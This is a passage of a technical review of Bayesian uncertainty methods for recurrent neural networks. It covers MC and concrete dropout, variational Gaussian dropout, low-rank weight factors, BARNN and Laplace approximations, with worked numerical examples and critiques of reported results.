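Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018) compared the two kinds of mask directly in *Pushing the Bounds of Dropout*, tuning both extensively on the Penn Treebank. With 10 million weights, test perplexity was 57.5 with shared masks and 58.6 with new masks at each step. With 24 million weights, it was 56.0 and 56.9. Both differences are less than 0.02 nats per word. They also found that embedding dropout added nothing once they had dropout on the inputs. In Gal and Ghahramani's experiments, adding embedding dropout to a rival dropout method reduced the large network's perplexity from 118.7 to 86.0, so its value may depend on how well the rest of the regularisation is tuned.

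The LSTM's memory cell probably explains why new masks do so little harm. The masks affect what the gates receive, but the cell passes from step to step without being masked, so it can retain information that a plain recurrent network would lose. Melis and colleagues make no claim about plain networks.

They also derive new masks from variational inference, by giving the network separate weights and a separate prior at every step. The penalty then counts $T$ times, which is correct for a model whose weights change over time, like BARNN. Mask sharing therefore follows from assuming that one unknown set of weights generated the whole sequence, and variational inference alone doesn't require it. Similar perplexities also don't imply similar uncertainty in long forecasts, as the earlier 20-step example showed.

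Melis and colleagues' results on averaging are more damaging to the Bayesian reading. On the Penn Treebank, their network had a test perplexity of 58.6 with dropout off and 56.5 with MC dropout. Keeping dropout off and dividing all the softmax scores by a single number, the temperature, chosen on validation data, gave 56.0. The best average, with dropout rates reduced to 80% of their training values, reached 55.3. Most of the gain therefore came from making every prediction less extreme, which helps with rare words and requires no information about which predictions are uncertain. On handwritten digits, where the labels are equally common in training and test data, averaging increased the loss from 0.070 to 0.100. Less extreme predictions may also explain some of the gain from 75.2 to 73.4 in the table above.

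Melis and colleagues also prove that the dropout objective is a lower bound on the log-probability under both the Bayesian average of the masks' predictions and a geometric average, so the objective doesn't determine which average to use. Suppose two masks give the correct one of two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Training maximises the average log-probability, which is $\log 0.67$. The Bayesian average, which is the ordinary mean, gives the word 0.70, and the geometric average, rescaled so that the two words' probabilities add up to 1, gives it 0.75. The Bayesian reading is still possible, but the choice between averages has to be based on validation results or on other reasons for believing in the weight distribution.

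### A spread that more data does not reduce

A more basic objection, which Osband raised in 2016 and Melis and colleagues report, is that the dropout distribution doesn't concentrate as data accumulate. If we ignore the tiny $\sigma^2$, the variance of one weight is $p(1-p)m^2$. With a learned mean $m$ of 1 and a rate $p$ of 0.5, the variance is 0.25, whether the network was trained on a hundred examples or a hundred million.

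Changing the means during training doesn't solve the problem. In the one-weight series, where the squared past values sum to 99 and the products $y_t y_{t-1}$ sum to 50, the exact posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.10. Fitting the dropout distribution at a rate of 0.5 gives $m = 0.5$, so the weight is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. Its mean and standard deviation are both 0.25. With a hundred times as much data, the exact posterior's standard deviation falls to 0.01, but the dropout distribution's stays at 0.25.

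A wide network can do better by spreading a signal over many units. If 25 units share the weight and their total averages 0.5, a dropout rate of 0.5 gives the total a standard deviation of 0.10. This happens to match the posterior for the smaller amount of data, but the standard deviation depends on the number of units and the dropout rate. In general, as the training set grows, the weight decay becomes negligible and training minimises the expected loss under dropout. The minimum is the same for any large number of examples, and the weights there usually still have some spread.

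In a partial reply, Gal and Ghahramani report that their tanh networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 started with different spreads but had almost the same spread after training. The rate alone therefore doesn't determine the spread, because the means can compensate for it. This result doesn't establish that the spread shrinks with more data.

In one of Gal and Ghahramani's experiments, a program in a simulated world with rewards and penalties used a random dropout pass to choose each action. Its average reward passed 1 within 25 training batches, while a program that explored by making occasional random moves took 175. But the dropout program stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which Gal and Ghahramani think is because it was still sampling random moves.

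### Learning the dropout rate

In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) address this problem by learning the dropout rate along with the weights. They agree that a fixed rate is a defect, because the network can then reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it also needs those weights to fit the data. The rates can be searched by hand, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of layers.

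Once $p$ can change, the entropy term $-H(p)$ in the KL divergence pushes the dropout rate towards 0.5, where the masks are most random. Fitting the data pushes the rate lower, because noise makes the fit worse, and this effect grows with the number of examples.

Gradient descent can't adjust $p$ directly, because a mask entry jumps between 0 and 1. Gal and colleagues replace it with a smooth version,

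$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigm}\Big(\tfrac{1}{t}\big[\log p - \log(1-p) + \log u - \log(1-u)\big]\Big),$$

where $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and a value of $\tilde z$ near 1 means that the unit is off. At a low temperature such as $t = 0.1$, most values are close to 0 or 1. With $p = 0.2$, for example, $u = 0.9$ gives 0.9997. The random number $u$ doesn't depend on $p$, so backpropagation can compute a gradient for the rate. In a recurrent network, each $u$ would have to stay the same for the whole sequence.

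They tested the method by fitting a straight line with a network of three 1,024-unit layers. The learned dropout rates were near 0.5 with 10 data points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and epistemic uncertainty was lower with more data. In the pendulum task of Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen, a model with learned rates matched the reward of one with a fixed rate of 0.1, and its uncertainty decreased from episode to episode.

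Accuracy gains were less consistent. On nine regression datasets, learned dropout rates gave a higher log-likelihood than hand-tuned dropout on four and a lower one on five, even after an extra step to refit the noise level. On road scenes, they raised the overlap between predicted and correct regions from 67.2% to 67.4% and improved calibration. All of these experiments used feedforward networks.

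Learning the rate makes the spread respond to data, but not necessarily at the right speed. In the one-weight series, the best rate is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{A m^2/2}},$$

where $A$ is the posterior precision and $m = 0.5$. With a precision of 10, the rate is 0.22 and the standard deviation of the weight is 0.21, compared with 0.32 for the posterior. With a precision of 100, the rate is about four in a million and the standard deviation is 0.001, a hundredth of the correct value. The distribution can express doubt about whether the weight is zero, but not about whether it is 0.4 or 0.6. Sharing one rate across a layer prevents such a sudden collapse, since many units then have to agree on it.

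### Gaussian noise in place of masks

Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, use continuous noise, which can express small doubts about a non-zero weight. They multiply each weight $\theta$ by noise with mean 1:

$$w = \theta\,\xi, \qquad \xi \sim N(1, \alpha), \qquad \alpha = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This noise has the same mean and variance as a dropout mask divided by $1-p$, so a dropout rate of 0.5 corresponds to $\alpha = 1$ and a rate of 0.2 to $\alpha = 0.25$. The method is usually called variational dropout, which is confusing because later papers also use that name for Gal and Ghahramani's shared masks.

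If the noise is independent for each weight, the weights have Gaussian distributions $N(\theta, \alpha\theta^2)$, and so do the sums that enter the next layer. For inputs $a_i$ and weights with means $\mu_{ij}$ and variances $\sigma_{ij}^2$,

$$b_j \sim N\Big(\sum_i a_i\, \mu_{ij},\; \sum_i a_i^2\, \sigma_{ij}^2\Big).$$

The local reparametrisation trick samples these sums directly. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it needs 1,000 random numbers per example instead of a million. In Kingma and colleagues' test, a pass through the training data took 7.4 seconds with the trick, compared with 1,635 seconds when weights were drawn separately for each example. Early in training, the trick also reduced the variance of the top layer's gradient to about a sixth of what it was when all examples in a minibatch shared one weight draw.

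Because this trick conflicts with the shared-draw rule, Kingma and colleagues' other version suits recurrent networks better. It uses one noise value for each row of weights, so a program can store a few hundred numbers per sequence and reuse them at every step.

They also learn $\alpha$ per layer, unit or weight. In the one-weight series with a posterior precision of 100, the fitted distribution has mean 0.48 and standard deviation 0.10, close to the exact values of 0.5 and 0.10. In their image tests, learning the noise level worked at least as well as fixing it or using ordinary dropout, with the clearest gains in small networks. They had to restrict $\alpha$ to at most 1 because training got stuck at larger values.

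The weakness of variational Gaussian dropout is its prior. Ordinary Gaussian dropout has no weight decay, so Kingma and colleagues wanted a KL divergence that didn't depend on $\theta$. The only prior that achieves this is log-uniform, $p(w) \propto 1/|w|$. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*, show that this prior generally leaves no posterior to approximate. The area under $1/|w|$ is infinite near zero, and a typical network still gives the data nonzero probability when one weight is exactly zero. The product of prior and likelihood therefore also has infinite area and can't be rescaled into a probability distribution.

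Cutting the prior off close to zero makes the area finite, but *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) shows that the posterior can then depend on the cut-off. In the one-weight series, when the squares sum to 9 and the products to 5, the posterior probability that the weight is within 0.01 of zero is 44% with a cut-off at 0.0001 and 93% with one at $10^{-38}$. When the sums are 99 and 50, the probability is 0.1% even with the smaller cut-off. The problem therefore has little practical effect on weights that the data determine well, but it is serious for poorly determined weights, whose uncertainty matters most.

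Hron and colleagues conclude that the method is a form of penalised maximum likelihood, which may still predict well. Replacing the log-uniform prior with a Gaussian removes the fault. The version with independent noise then becomes the mean-field method of the previous section, with $\sigma^2 = \alpha\theta^2$.

### An infinite penalty

Gal and Ghahramani use a proper Gaussian prior, so their model does have a posterior, but Hron and colleagues find a fault in the approximating distribution. True dropout has $\sigma = 0$, which puts all the probability for a row on two points. A Gaussian prior gives any two points zero probability, so the KL divergence is undefined. Kingma and colleagues' version with one noise value per row has the same problem, because it puts all the probability on a line.

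The small $\sigma$ in Gal and Ghahramani's mixture avoids this but makes the penalty very large. For a row of 650 weights, the constant part of the penalty is 2,668 nats when $\sigma = 0.01$ and 4,165 nats when $\sigma = 0.001$, and it grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero. An LSTM layer with 650 units has 5,200 such rows, so $\sigma = 0.01$ adds 13.9 million nats per layer, more than the 8.6 million nats lost by guessing every word of the Penn Treebank training text uniformly. The ELBO is then still a valid bound on $\log p(D)$, but far too loose to be informative.

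Hron and colleagues also fix this problem by subtracting the growing constant, which doesn't depend on the learned means. They prove that the remainder converges to $\mathbb{E}_q[\log q - \log p]$, where $q$ now assigns probabilities to points and $p$ is still a density. They call this limit the quasi-KL divergence. Replacing the prior with a distribution on an ever finer grid leads to the same limit. The quasi-KL divergence has the same gradients as Gal and Ghahramani's objective, so existing dropout networks don't need retraining.

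However, the repaired objective no longer bounds the probability of the data, so it is unreliable for choosing the width of the prior. Hron and colleagues suggest that this may be why practitioners usually have to choose such settings by measuring error on validation data.

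## Correlated, low-rank and time-varying weight distributions

Mean-field Gaussians leave out correlations between weights, and the spread of dropout's weight distribution responds poorly to the amount of data. Writing each weight matrix as a product of random factors gives a distribution with learned spreads and correlations, usually with fewer parameters than a mean-field Gaussian.

### Random factors

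In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens write each $m \times n$ weight matrix as a product of two thinner ones:

$$W = AB^\top, \qquad W_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} A_{ik} B_{jk}.$$

Here $A$ is $m \times r$, $B$ is $n \times r$, and $r$ is the rank. Every entry of $A$ and $B$ has its own independent Gaussian, and training otherwise follows Bayes by Backprop. The number of random entries falls from $mn$ to $r(m+n)$. One $64 \times 256$ matrix in the paper's LSTM has 16,384 weights, while its rank-20 factors have 6,400 entries. The saving disappears as the rank approaches the smaller dimension of the matrix. The LSTM's input matrix is $15 \times 256$ with rank 14, so its factors have 3,794 entries in place of 3,840 weights.

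Although the entries of the factors are independent, the weights are not. Two weights in the same row share the same entries of $A$, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(W_{ij}, W_{ij'}) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \mathrm{Var}(A_{ik})\, \mathbb{E}[B_{jk}]\, \mathbb{E}[B_{j'k}],$$

and the same holds for columns with $A$ and $B$ exchanged. Weights that share neither a row nor a column depend on different entries and remain independent.

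These correlations can solve the earlier problem of two inputs that almost always have the same value, where each weight had a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation was −0.95. Suppose the rank is 2, with $A$ close to $(1, 1)$ for the first input and $(1, -1)$ for the second. The two weights are then close to $b_1 + b_2$ and $b_1 - b_2$. If $b_1$ has variance 0.025 and $b_2$ has variance 0.975, the weights have the right variances and correlation. Near-certain entries of $A$ incur a large KL penalty, but all the layer's outputs use the same $A$, so the penalty is shared among them. Training may not find such a solution.

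The title uses the word "singular" because the rank of $AB^\top$ never exceeds $r$. The $64 \times 256$ matrices of rank 20 form a 6,000-dimensional surface in a 16,384-dimensional space, and this surface has zero volume. A Gaussian prior on $W$ itself would therefore make the KL penalty infinite, the fault Hron and colleagues found in dropout. Toure and Stephens avoid this by putting the prior on $A$ and $B$. The low-rank network is then the model itself, not an approximation to a full-rank one, and its weight distribution can't represent uncertainty about whether the rank is high enough.

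How much a low-rank approximation loses depends on the matrix. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 components, whose sizes are its singular values, and Toure and Stephens bound this loss by the squared sizes of the discarded components. In their feedforward network for predicting deaths in intensive care, the 15 largest components of each trained matrix accounted for about 74% of the total squared size, so a rank of 15 loses about a quarter of it. They also derive a bound on the error on new data that tightens as the rank falls. For their LSTM, this bound is informative only up to a rank of about 11, below the ranks of 14 and 20 that they used.

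### Rank-1 noise on a fixed matrix

Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors*, keep a full matrix of ordinary weights and multiply it by random factors:

$$W' = W \circ (u v^\top).$$

Training learns a single value for each entry of $W$ and a distribution for each entry of the vectors $u$ and $v$. The $64 \times 256$ matrix needs only 320 random numbers. Multiplying by $u$ and $v$ is the same as scaling each input and output of the layer. Every sequence in a minibatch can therefore have its own weight draw with little extra computation and keep it at every time step, which satisfies the shared-draw rule.

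The distribution is less flexible than one with random factors of higher rank. A weight of zero in $W$ stays at zero in every draw. In the two-input example, if both weights are positive, the shared output factor raises and lowers them together, whereas in the posterior, one rises as the other falls. Dusenberry and colleagues add flexibility by giving $u$ and $v$ a mixture of four Gaussians, so each component acts like a member of an ensemble that shares $W$. In a large image classifier, a mixture of ten components adds 0.4% to the number of parameters, while ten separate networks add 900%.

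They tested the method with LSTMs that predict from hospital records whether a patient will die. These are averages over 25 runs:

| Method | Test NLL | Area under precision–recall curve | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.213 | 0.390 | 0.0135 |
| Distribution over all weights | 0.221 | 0.373 | 0.0161 |
| Rank-1 Gaussian | 0.209 | 0.391 | 0.0132 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.206 | 0.396 | 0.0103 |

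In Dusenberry and colleagues' results, the deep ensemble did better than the rank-1 network on all three measures, although they write that the rank-1 network beat all the other methods. The rank-1 network improved only slightly on an ordinary LSTM. Using a distribution over all the weights did worse than using none, so reducing the number of random quantities helped here. Replacing the Gaussians with heavy-tailed Cauchy distributions lowered the area under the precision–recall curve to 0.383. Dusenberry and colleagues suspect that occasional extreme draws make training unstable when a network runs for hundreds of steps.

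### Air quality in Beijing

Toure and Stephens compared these methods on air-quality forecasts. Two-layer LSTMs with 64 units per layer predicted the next hour's concentration of fine particles from 24 hours of weather and pollution data. The training set had 29,213 of these windows and the test set 6,260. Another 20,050 windows from Guangzhou, a city with a subtropical climate, were used to test whether predictions were less certain on unfamiliar data. The results are averages over four runs, or five for SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through.

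| Method | Mean absolute error (µg/m³) | ECE | Coverage of 95% intervals | AUROC for detecting Guangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 10.55 | 0.111 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Low-rank | 10.63 | 0.114 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Rank-1 | 10.80 | 0.307 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Ensemble of five | 10.45 | 0.317 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| SWAG | 10.54 | 0.216 | 0.97 | 0.59 |

The paper presents the low-rank network's coverage as the best in its main comparison, but that coverage is 16 percentage points below the intended 95%. SWAG's coverage is closer to 95%, but its intervals are much wider, averaging 87 µg/m³. Its ECE is high, probably because its intervals are also too wide at lower confidence levels.

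The coverage figures may not be comparable, because some intervals seem to leave out observation noise. SWAG's intervals include it, but the paper doesn't specify whether those of the mean-field, low-rank and rank-1 networks do. It describes the ensemble as using noise estimated from validation errors, but the ensemble's intervals probably omit this noise, because their coverage is only 31%. SWAG's root-mean-square error was 17.3 µg/m³. If the ensemble's validation errors were about as large, intervals that included the noise would extend at least 34 µg/m³ either side of the forecast. The ensemble's mean absolute error was 10.45 µg/m³, so at most 31% of its errors could exceed 34 µg/m³, and coverage would have to be at least 69%.

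If the low-rank intervals also reflect only uncertainty about the weights, their 79% coverage is not evidence of a good weight distribution. When data are plentiful, accurate intervals of this kind would cover far fewer outcomes, as in the one-weight series. Training also multiplied the usual KL penalty by 0.09 in the mean-field, low-rank and rank-1 networks. This is like counting the data 11 times, and it makes the learned spreads too narrow.

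The detection results are more trustworthy, since adding the same noise variance to every forecast doesn't change which forecasts are the most uncertain. The mean-field network did no better than guessing at telling Guangzhou from Beijing, while the low-rank network nearly matched the ensemble. The two Bayesian networks were almost identical on the other measures. The mean-field network's poor detection fits the earlier finding that independent Gaussians give too little variance to unfamiliar combinations of inputs. However, Toure and Stephens chose the ranks using trial runs that compared detection as well as error and calibration, which may have favoured the low-rank network.

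Within Beijing, the mean-field uncertainty was still useful. Discarding the 20% of forecasts with the highest uncertainty reduced the mean absolute error to 8.82 for the mean-field network and 8.71 for the low-rank one, but only to 9.21 for the ensemble and 9.42 for the rank-1 network. The ensemble made the best forecasts overall, but its uncertainty was a poorer guide to which forecasts had large errors.

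The paper reports 47,000 parameters for the low-rank LSTM and 132,000 for the mean-field one. Its counts for ordinary networks are inconsistent, with 33,000 parameters for one network and 330,000 for five. The matrix sizes imply about 54,000 for one.

### Low-rank distributions in other networks

Toure and Stephens also trained small transformers to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive, and used news articles as the unfamiliar data. The low-rank network had 1.5 million parameters, compared with 19.8 million for the mean-field network and 49.6 million for an ensemble of five. It was 80.6% accurate, compared with 75.2% for the mean-field network and 82.5% for the ensemble. Its NLL of 0.527 was better than the mean-field network's 0.552, but worse than a single ordinary network's 0.490 and the ensemble's 0.434.

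In a single run, an ensemble of five low-rank networks did better than any of these, with an NLL of 0.415. Its AUROC for detecting news articles was 0.73, compared with 0.66 for the ordinary ensemble, and it had only about 7.4 million parameters. One run is limited evidence, but the result suggests that low-rank distributions and ensembles capture partly different uncertainty.

The intensive-care network showed a similar trade-off between detection and likelihood. With newborns as the unfamiliar patients, the low-rank network detected them with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the mean-field network and 0.74 for the ensemble. But it gave worse probabilities for familiar patients, with an NLL of 0.433 compared with 0.284 for an ordinary network.

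Having fewer parameters didn't reliably make training faster. The intensive-care network took 532 seconds to train with low-rank factors and 502 seconds with a mean-field distribution, because the factors require extra sampling and multiplication. The low-rank transformer trained in 8.2 minutes and the mean-field one in 23.1 minutes. But when both ran for the same number of steps, the low-rank one took 5.9 seconds and the mean-field one 6.5, so most of the difference probably came from how many steps each ran before stopping.

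### Weights that change with context

A distribution can also change along the sequence. Coscia, Welling and colleagues (2025), in *BARNN*, treat the weights at each step as new random variables:

$$p(y_{0:T}, w_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, w_t)\, p(w_t).$$

A small second network, the encoder, reads the past states and produces one positive number $a_t$ for each layer. In a recurrent network, it reads the latest input and the hidden state. The layer's weights at that step are

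$$w_t = a_t\, \Omega \circ (1 + \varepsilon_t), \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0, I),$$

where $\Omega$ is a matrix of ordinary learned weights. This is the multiplicative noise of Gaussian dropout, with a scale that depends on context.

Because $a_t$ multiplies both the mean and the noise, each weight's standard deviation always equals the size of its mean. Every weight therefore has a 16% chance of differing in sign from its entry in $\Omega$, whatever the context. The encoder can only change how much a noisy layer contributes compared with the noise-free parts of the network, not how precise the layer's weights are relative to their size.

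The prior is the average of the encoder's distributions over the training sequences, which Coscia and colleagues prove is the choice that maximises the ELBO. In practice, they use a Gaussian whose mean is $\bar a_t\, \Omega$ and whose standard deviation is $\tilde a_t\, |\Omega|$, where $\bar a_t$ and $\tilde a_t$ are the mean and root mean square of $a_t$ across a minibatch. The KL penalty for each weight is then

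$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{a_t - \bar a_t}{\tilde a_t}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{a_t}{\tilde a_t}\right)^2 - 1 - 2\log\frac{a_t}{\tilde a_t}\right].$$

If two sequences have scales of 0.5 and 1.5, their penalties are 0.50 and 0.21 nats per weight. If both have the same scale, the penalty is zero, so it discourages only differences between contexts.

Like the log-uniform prior of Kingma and colleagues, this prior makes the penalty independent of $\Omega$, but unlike the log-uniform prior, it has a finite integral. On artificial series made from sine waves, BARNN had an NLL of −0.166 with the new prior and −0.092 with the log-uniform one. The ECE was almost the same with both.

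### Equations and molecules

BARNN's main test was solving three equations: Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow; the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts; and the Korteweg–de Vries equation for shallow-water waves. The networks were Fourier neural operators, feedforward networks that predict a system's next state from its current one, rather than LSTMs. Each rollout lasted 320 steps, more than twice the length of the training trajectories. The results are averages over four training runs. In the last column, the network starts from many slightly altered initial states.

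| Equation and measure | BARNN | MC dropout | Altered initial states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, NLL | −2.51 | 0.06 | −2.01 |
| Burgers, ECE | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Burgers, root-mean-square error | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, NLL | −0.87 | −0.48 | −0.65 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, ECE | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, root-mean-square error | 0.217 | 0.172 | 0.222 |
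| Korteweg–de Vries, NLL | −0.94 | 0.40 | −0.37 |
| Korteweg–de Vries, ECE | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Korteweg–de Vries, root-mean-square error | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.090 |

BARNN had the best average NLL and ECE on all three equations, but dropout was more accurate on two of them. BARNN's lead was clear only on Burgers' equation. On the other two, the gap in NLL between BARNN and the altered initial states was smaller than the variation between training runs. Dropout might also have done better at a rate other than the 0.2 that Coscia and colleagues used. In a 140-step trial on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a rate of 0.5 improved the NLL from −0.42 to −1.25 and the ECE from 0.120 to 0.065. Coscia and colleagues didn't compare BARNN with a version that keeps one weight draw for the whole rollout, so the results don't show whether changing the weights at each step helped.

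Coscia and colleagues then used BARNN in a three-layer LSTM that generates molecules as strings of characters, trained on 1.9 million known molecules. 95.1% of its strings were chemically valid, compared with 94.6% for an LSTM with dropout and 93.0% for an ordinary LSTM. Many of the invalid strings open a ring of atoms and never close it. Avoiding this mistake requires using information from many characters earlier. BARNN made about 30% fewer ring errors than the LSTM with dropout, and the molecular weights of the molecules it generated were also closer to those in the training data.

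This experiment didn't measure calibration, so it provides no evidence about uncertainty in an LSTM. The gains may come from the encoder acting as an extra gate, since it scales each layer according to context, and they might be just as large with the noise removed.

### Context and limited data

BARNN's spread probably doesn't represent uncertainty due to limited training data. It draws new weights at every step, much as the model of Chung and colleagues draws new random states, so more training data doesn't necessarily narrow their distribution. BARNN learns only $\Omega$ and the encoder from the training set, with a single fixed setting of each.

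*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* notes that with unlimited data, a posterior concentrates and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, but nothing in BARNN makes this happen. If every context has the same scale, the penalty is zero for any amount of data, and each weight's standard deviation still equals the size of its mean. As with dropout, training can average the noise over many units, but the remaining spread doesn't measure how much data the network was trained on.

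The encoder also changes the model. In the joint distribution above, $w_t$ is independent of the earlier states, so an exact prediction would draw it from the prior, but BARNN draws it from the encoder's distribution. Coscia and colleagues call the variance between weight draws epistemic, but, as in the example from Wang and colleagues, the formula alone doesn't justify that label. They leave the roles of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty over time to later work.

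BARNN's spread can still be useful, because it grew along with the network's errors during the rollouts. The three equations have no randomness, so every forecast error comes from the network, apart from numerical error in the reference solutions. Training on sets of different sizes would show whether the spread also changes with the errors as the network learns more. Giving $\Omega$ its own distribution and keeping each draw for the whole sequence would represent uncertainty about $\Omega$ directly.

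### State-space models and adapters

Mamba, a newer recurrent design, shows that weights can vary with context without any randomness. It is a selective state-space model, which updates its hidden state by

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

*MambaSL* (2026), a paper on time-series classification, describes how learned linear maps compute $B_t$, $C_t$ and a step size $\Delta_t$ from the current input. The step size helps determine $\bar A_t$, and so how much of the old state remains. These quantities change at every step, but the maps that produce them are fixed.

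A Bayesian version could put a distribution over the weights of these maps and draw them once per sequence. Suppose the state is multiplied by $e^{-\Delta}$ at each step. If the draw gives $\Delta = 0.10$ throughout, 14% of the state remains after 20 steps, and if it gives $\Delta = 0.12$, 9% remains. The error compounds as in the earlier 20-step example, and here it affects long-term memory.

Tests of this idea are hard to find. The recurrent examples in *Beyond Point Forecasts* are all older designs, including LSTMs with dropout and a wind-speed model that combines gated recurrent units with convolutions and has a mixture of Gaussians over its weights.

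Researchers have also applied low-rank distributions to large transformer language models, using a fine-tuning method called LoRA. LoRA freezes each pretrained matrix and adds a trainable low-rank matrix, the adapter, to it. The sum can still have full rank, unlike $AB^\top$ alone. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the adapter a probability distribution whose structure comes from Gaussian processes. Ordinary LoRA is the limiting case in which the uncertainty disappears.

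The experiments used models with 7 to 30 billion parameters on common-sense reasoning, language modelling and mathematics. The method added about 420,000 parameters, and training took about 1.2 times the resources. Its largest reductions relative to ordinary LoRA were 84% in ECE and 76% in NLL, with similar accuracy. Reductions this large suggest that the ordinary fine-tuned models were very overconfident. Dividing their logits by a single temperature might have partly corrected this.

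*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* describes two other Bayesian adapter methods, which represent the distribution differently. One trains several adapters and pushes them apart, and the other fits a Gaussian around a single trained adapter. All of these methods keep the pretrained weights fixed, so disagreement between draws reflects only what the fine-tuning data left undetermined. If the pretrained model has learned something false and fine-tuning doesn't correct it, every draw may repeat the error with high confidence.

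## Local Gaussian approximations and filtering

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the weights of a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way. Filtering methods also keep a Gaussian over the weights, but they update it after every observation, which suits series that keep growing.

### The Laplace approximation

Training with weight decay ends near a peak of the posterior, $\hat w$. The slope is zero at a peak, so the first term of interest in a Taylor expansion is the quadratic one:

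$$-\log p(w \mid D) \approx \text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - \hat w)^\top H\, (w - \hat w).$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature, of the negative log posterior at $\hat w$. The right-hand side is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. With a single weight and a curvature of 25, the variance is 1/25 and the standard deviation is 0.2.

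The Laplace approximation is exact for the one-weight series because the log posterior is quadratic. In the two-peaked hidden-state example from the first section, the curvature at each peak is 14, which gives a standard deviation of 0.27. A Laplace approximation at one peak therefore puts almost no probability near the other, which is 14 standard deviations away.

For large networks, exact second derivatives take too much computation, and some are negative if training stopped short of a peak. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) describes two substitutes. The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix ignores the curvature of the network function itself. The empirical Fisher matrix uses squared gradients of the log-likelihood of the observed outcomes. In the hidden-state example, the Gauss–Newton matrix gives a standard deviation of 0.26 and the empirical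 Fisher gives 0.47, compared with 0.27 from the exact curvature. The empirical Fisher does badly here because it depends on the size of the network's errors. If the network had fitted its one observation perfectly, the gradient would have been zero, as if the observation carried no information.

### Making the covariance smaller

Two LSTM layers of 650 units each have 6.76 million weights, so their full covariance matrix has 46 trillion entries and takes up about 180 terabytes at four bytes per entry. The computation needed to sample from it grows with the cube of the number of weights.

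The diagonal version keeps only the curvature for each individual weight. Duffield and colleagues note that it needs just one more pass through the data after training and memory for one number per weight. In the earlier example of two correlated weights, it gives the same variances as the best mean-field fit, which are about a tenth of the correct values.

The Kronecker-factored version keeps correlations within each weight matrix. If $a$ is a layer's input and $g$ is the gradient at its output, the gradient for the weights is the product of the two, and

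$$H_{\text{layer}} \approx N\; \mathbb{E}[a a^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[g g^\top],$$

plus the prior precision, for $N$ examples. The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. For a 650-by-650 weight matrix, the two factors have 845,000 entries between them, in place of some 89 billion covariances. The price is an assumption that inputs and output gradients are independent.

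Last-layer Laplace treats everything below the output layer as fixed. For a forecaster with one output, hidden state $h$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the predictive variance is $\sigma^2 + h^\top \Sigma h$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the output weights. With 64 hidden units and a bias, $\Sigma$ has only 4,225 entries. But the predictive variance leaves out uncertainty about the gate weights, and therefore about what the network should have retained from earlier inputs. An LSTM's hidden state is bounded, so the variance from the weights is bounded too, as with dropout.

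### Curvature when weights are reused

Computing the Gauss–Newton and Fisher matrices requires squaring a recurrent weight's gradient. That gradient is a sum over time steps, so its square includes products of contributions from different steps. Squaring each contribution before summing omits these products.

In the 20-step network $h_t = w\,h_{t-1}$ with $w = 0.9$, each step contributes 0.135 to the derivative of the final state. The shortcut replaces the square of the sum of these contributions, 7.30, with the sum of their squares, 0.36. It therefore understates the information in the data by a factor of 20, and with a weak prior the standard deviation comes out 4.5 times too large. If the contributions had opposite signs, the shortcut would overstate the information instead. Truncating backpropagation at 10 steps halves the sum and doubles the standard deviation.

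A diagonal approximation avoids the first problem if it sums each sequence's gradients over time before squaring them. Kronecker factors are harder to correct, because a sum of products over time steps can no longer be written as the product of one input and one gradient. Duffield and colleagues report that the Kronecker-factored method was extended from feedforward layers to recurrent networks in 2018, and more recently to weight-sharing networks in general.

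### Linearised predictions

One can sample weights from the Gaussian and run the network with each draw, or replace the network with its tangent at $\hat w$:

$$f(x, w) \approx f(x, \hat w) + J\,(w - \hat w), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(f) \approx J\, \Sigma\, J^\top,$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. This avoids sampling large sets of weights. It is also consistent with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the exact curvature of the tangent model. For a recurrent network, however, the tangent gets worse as the sequence gets longer. With $w \sim N(0.9, 0.05^2)$ in the same network, the standard deviations of the state are:

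| Step | Linearised | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

By step 20, the linearised distribution also gives an 18% probability to negative states, which $w^{20}$ can never produce.

### SWAG

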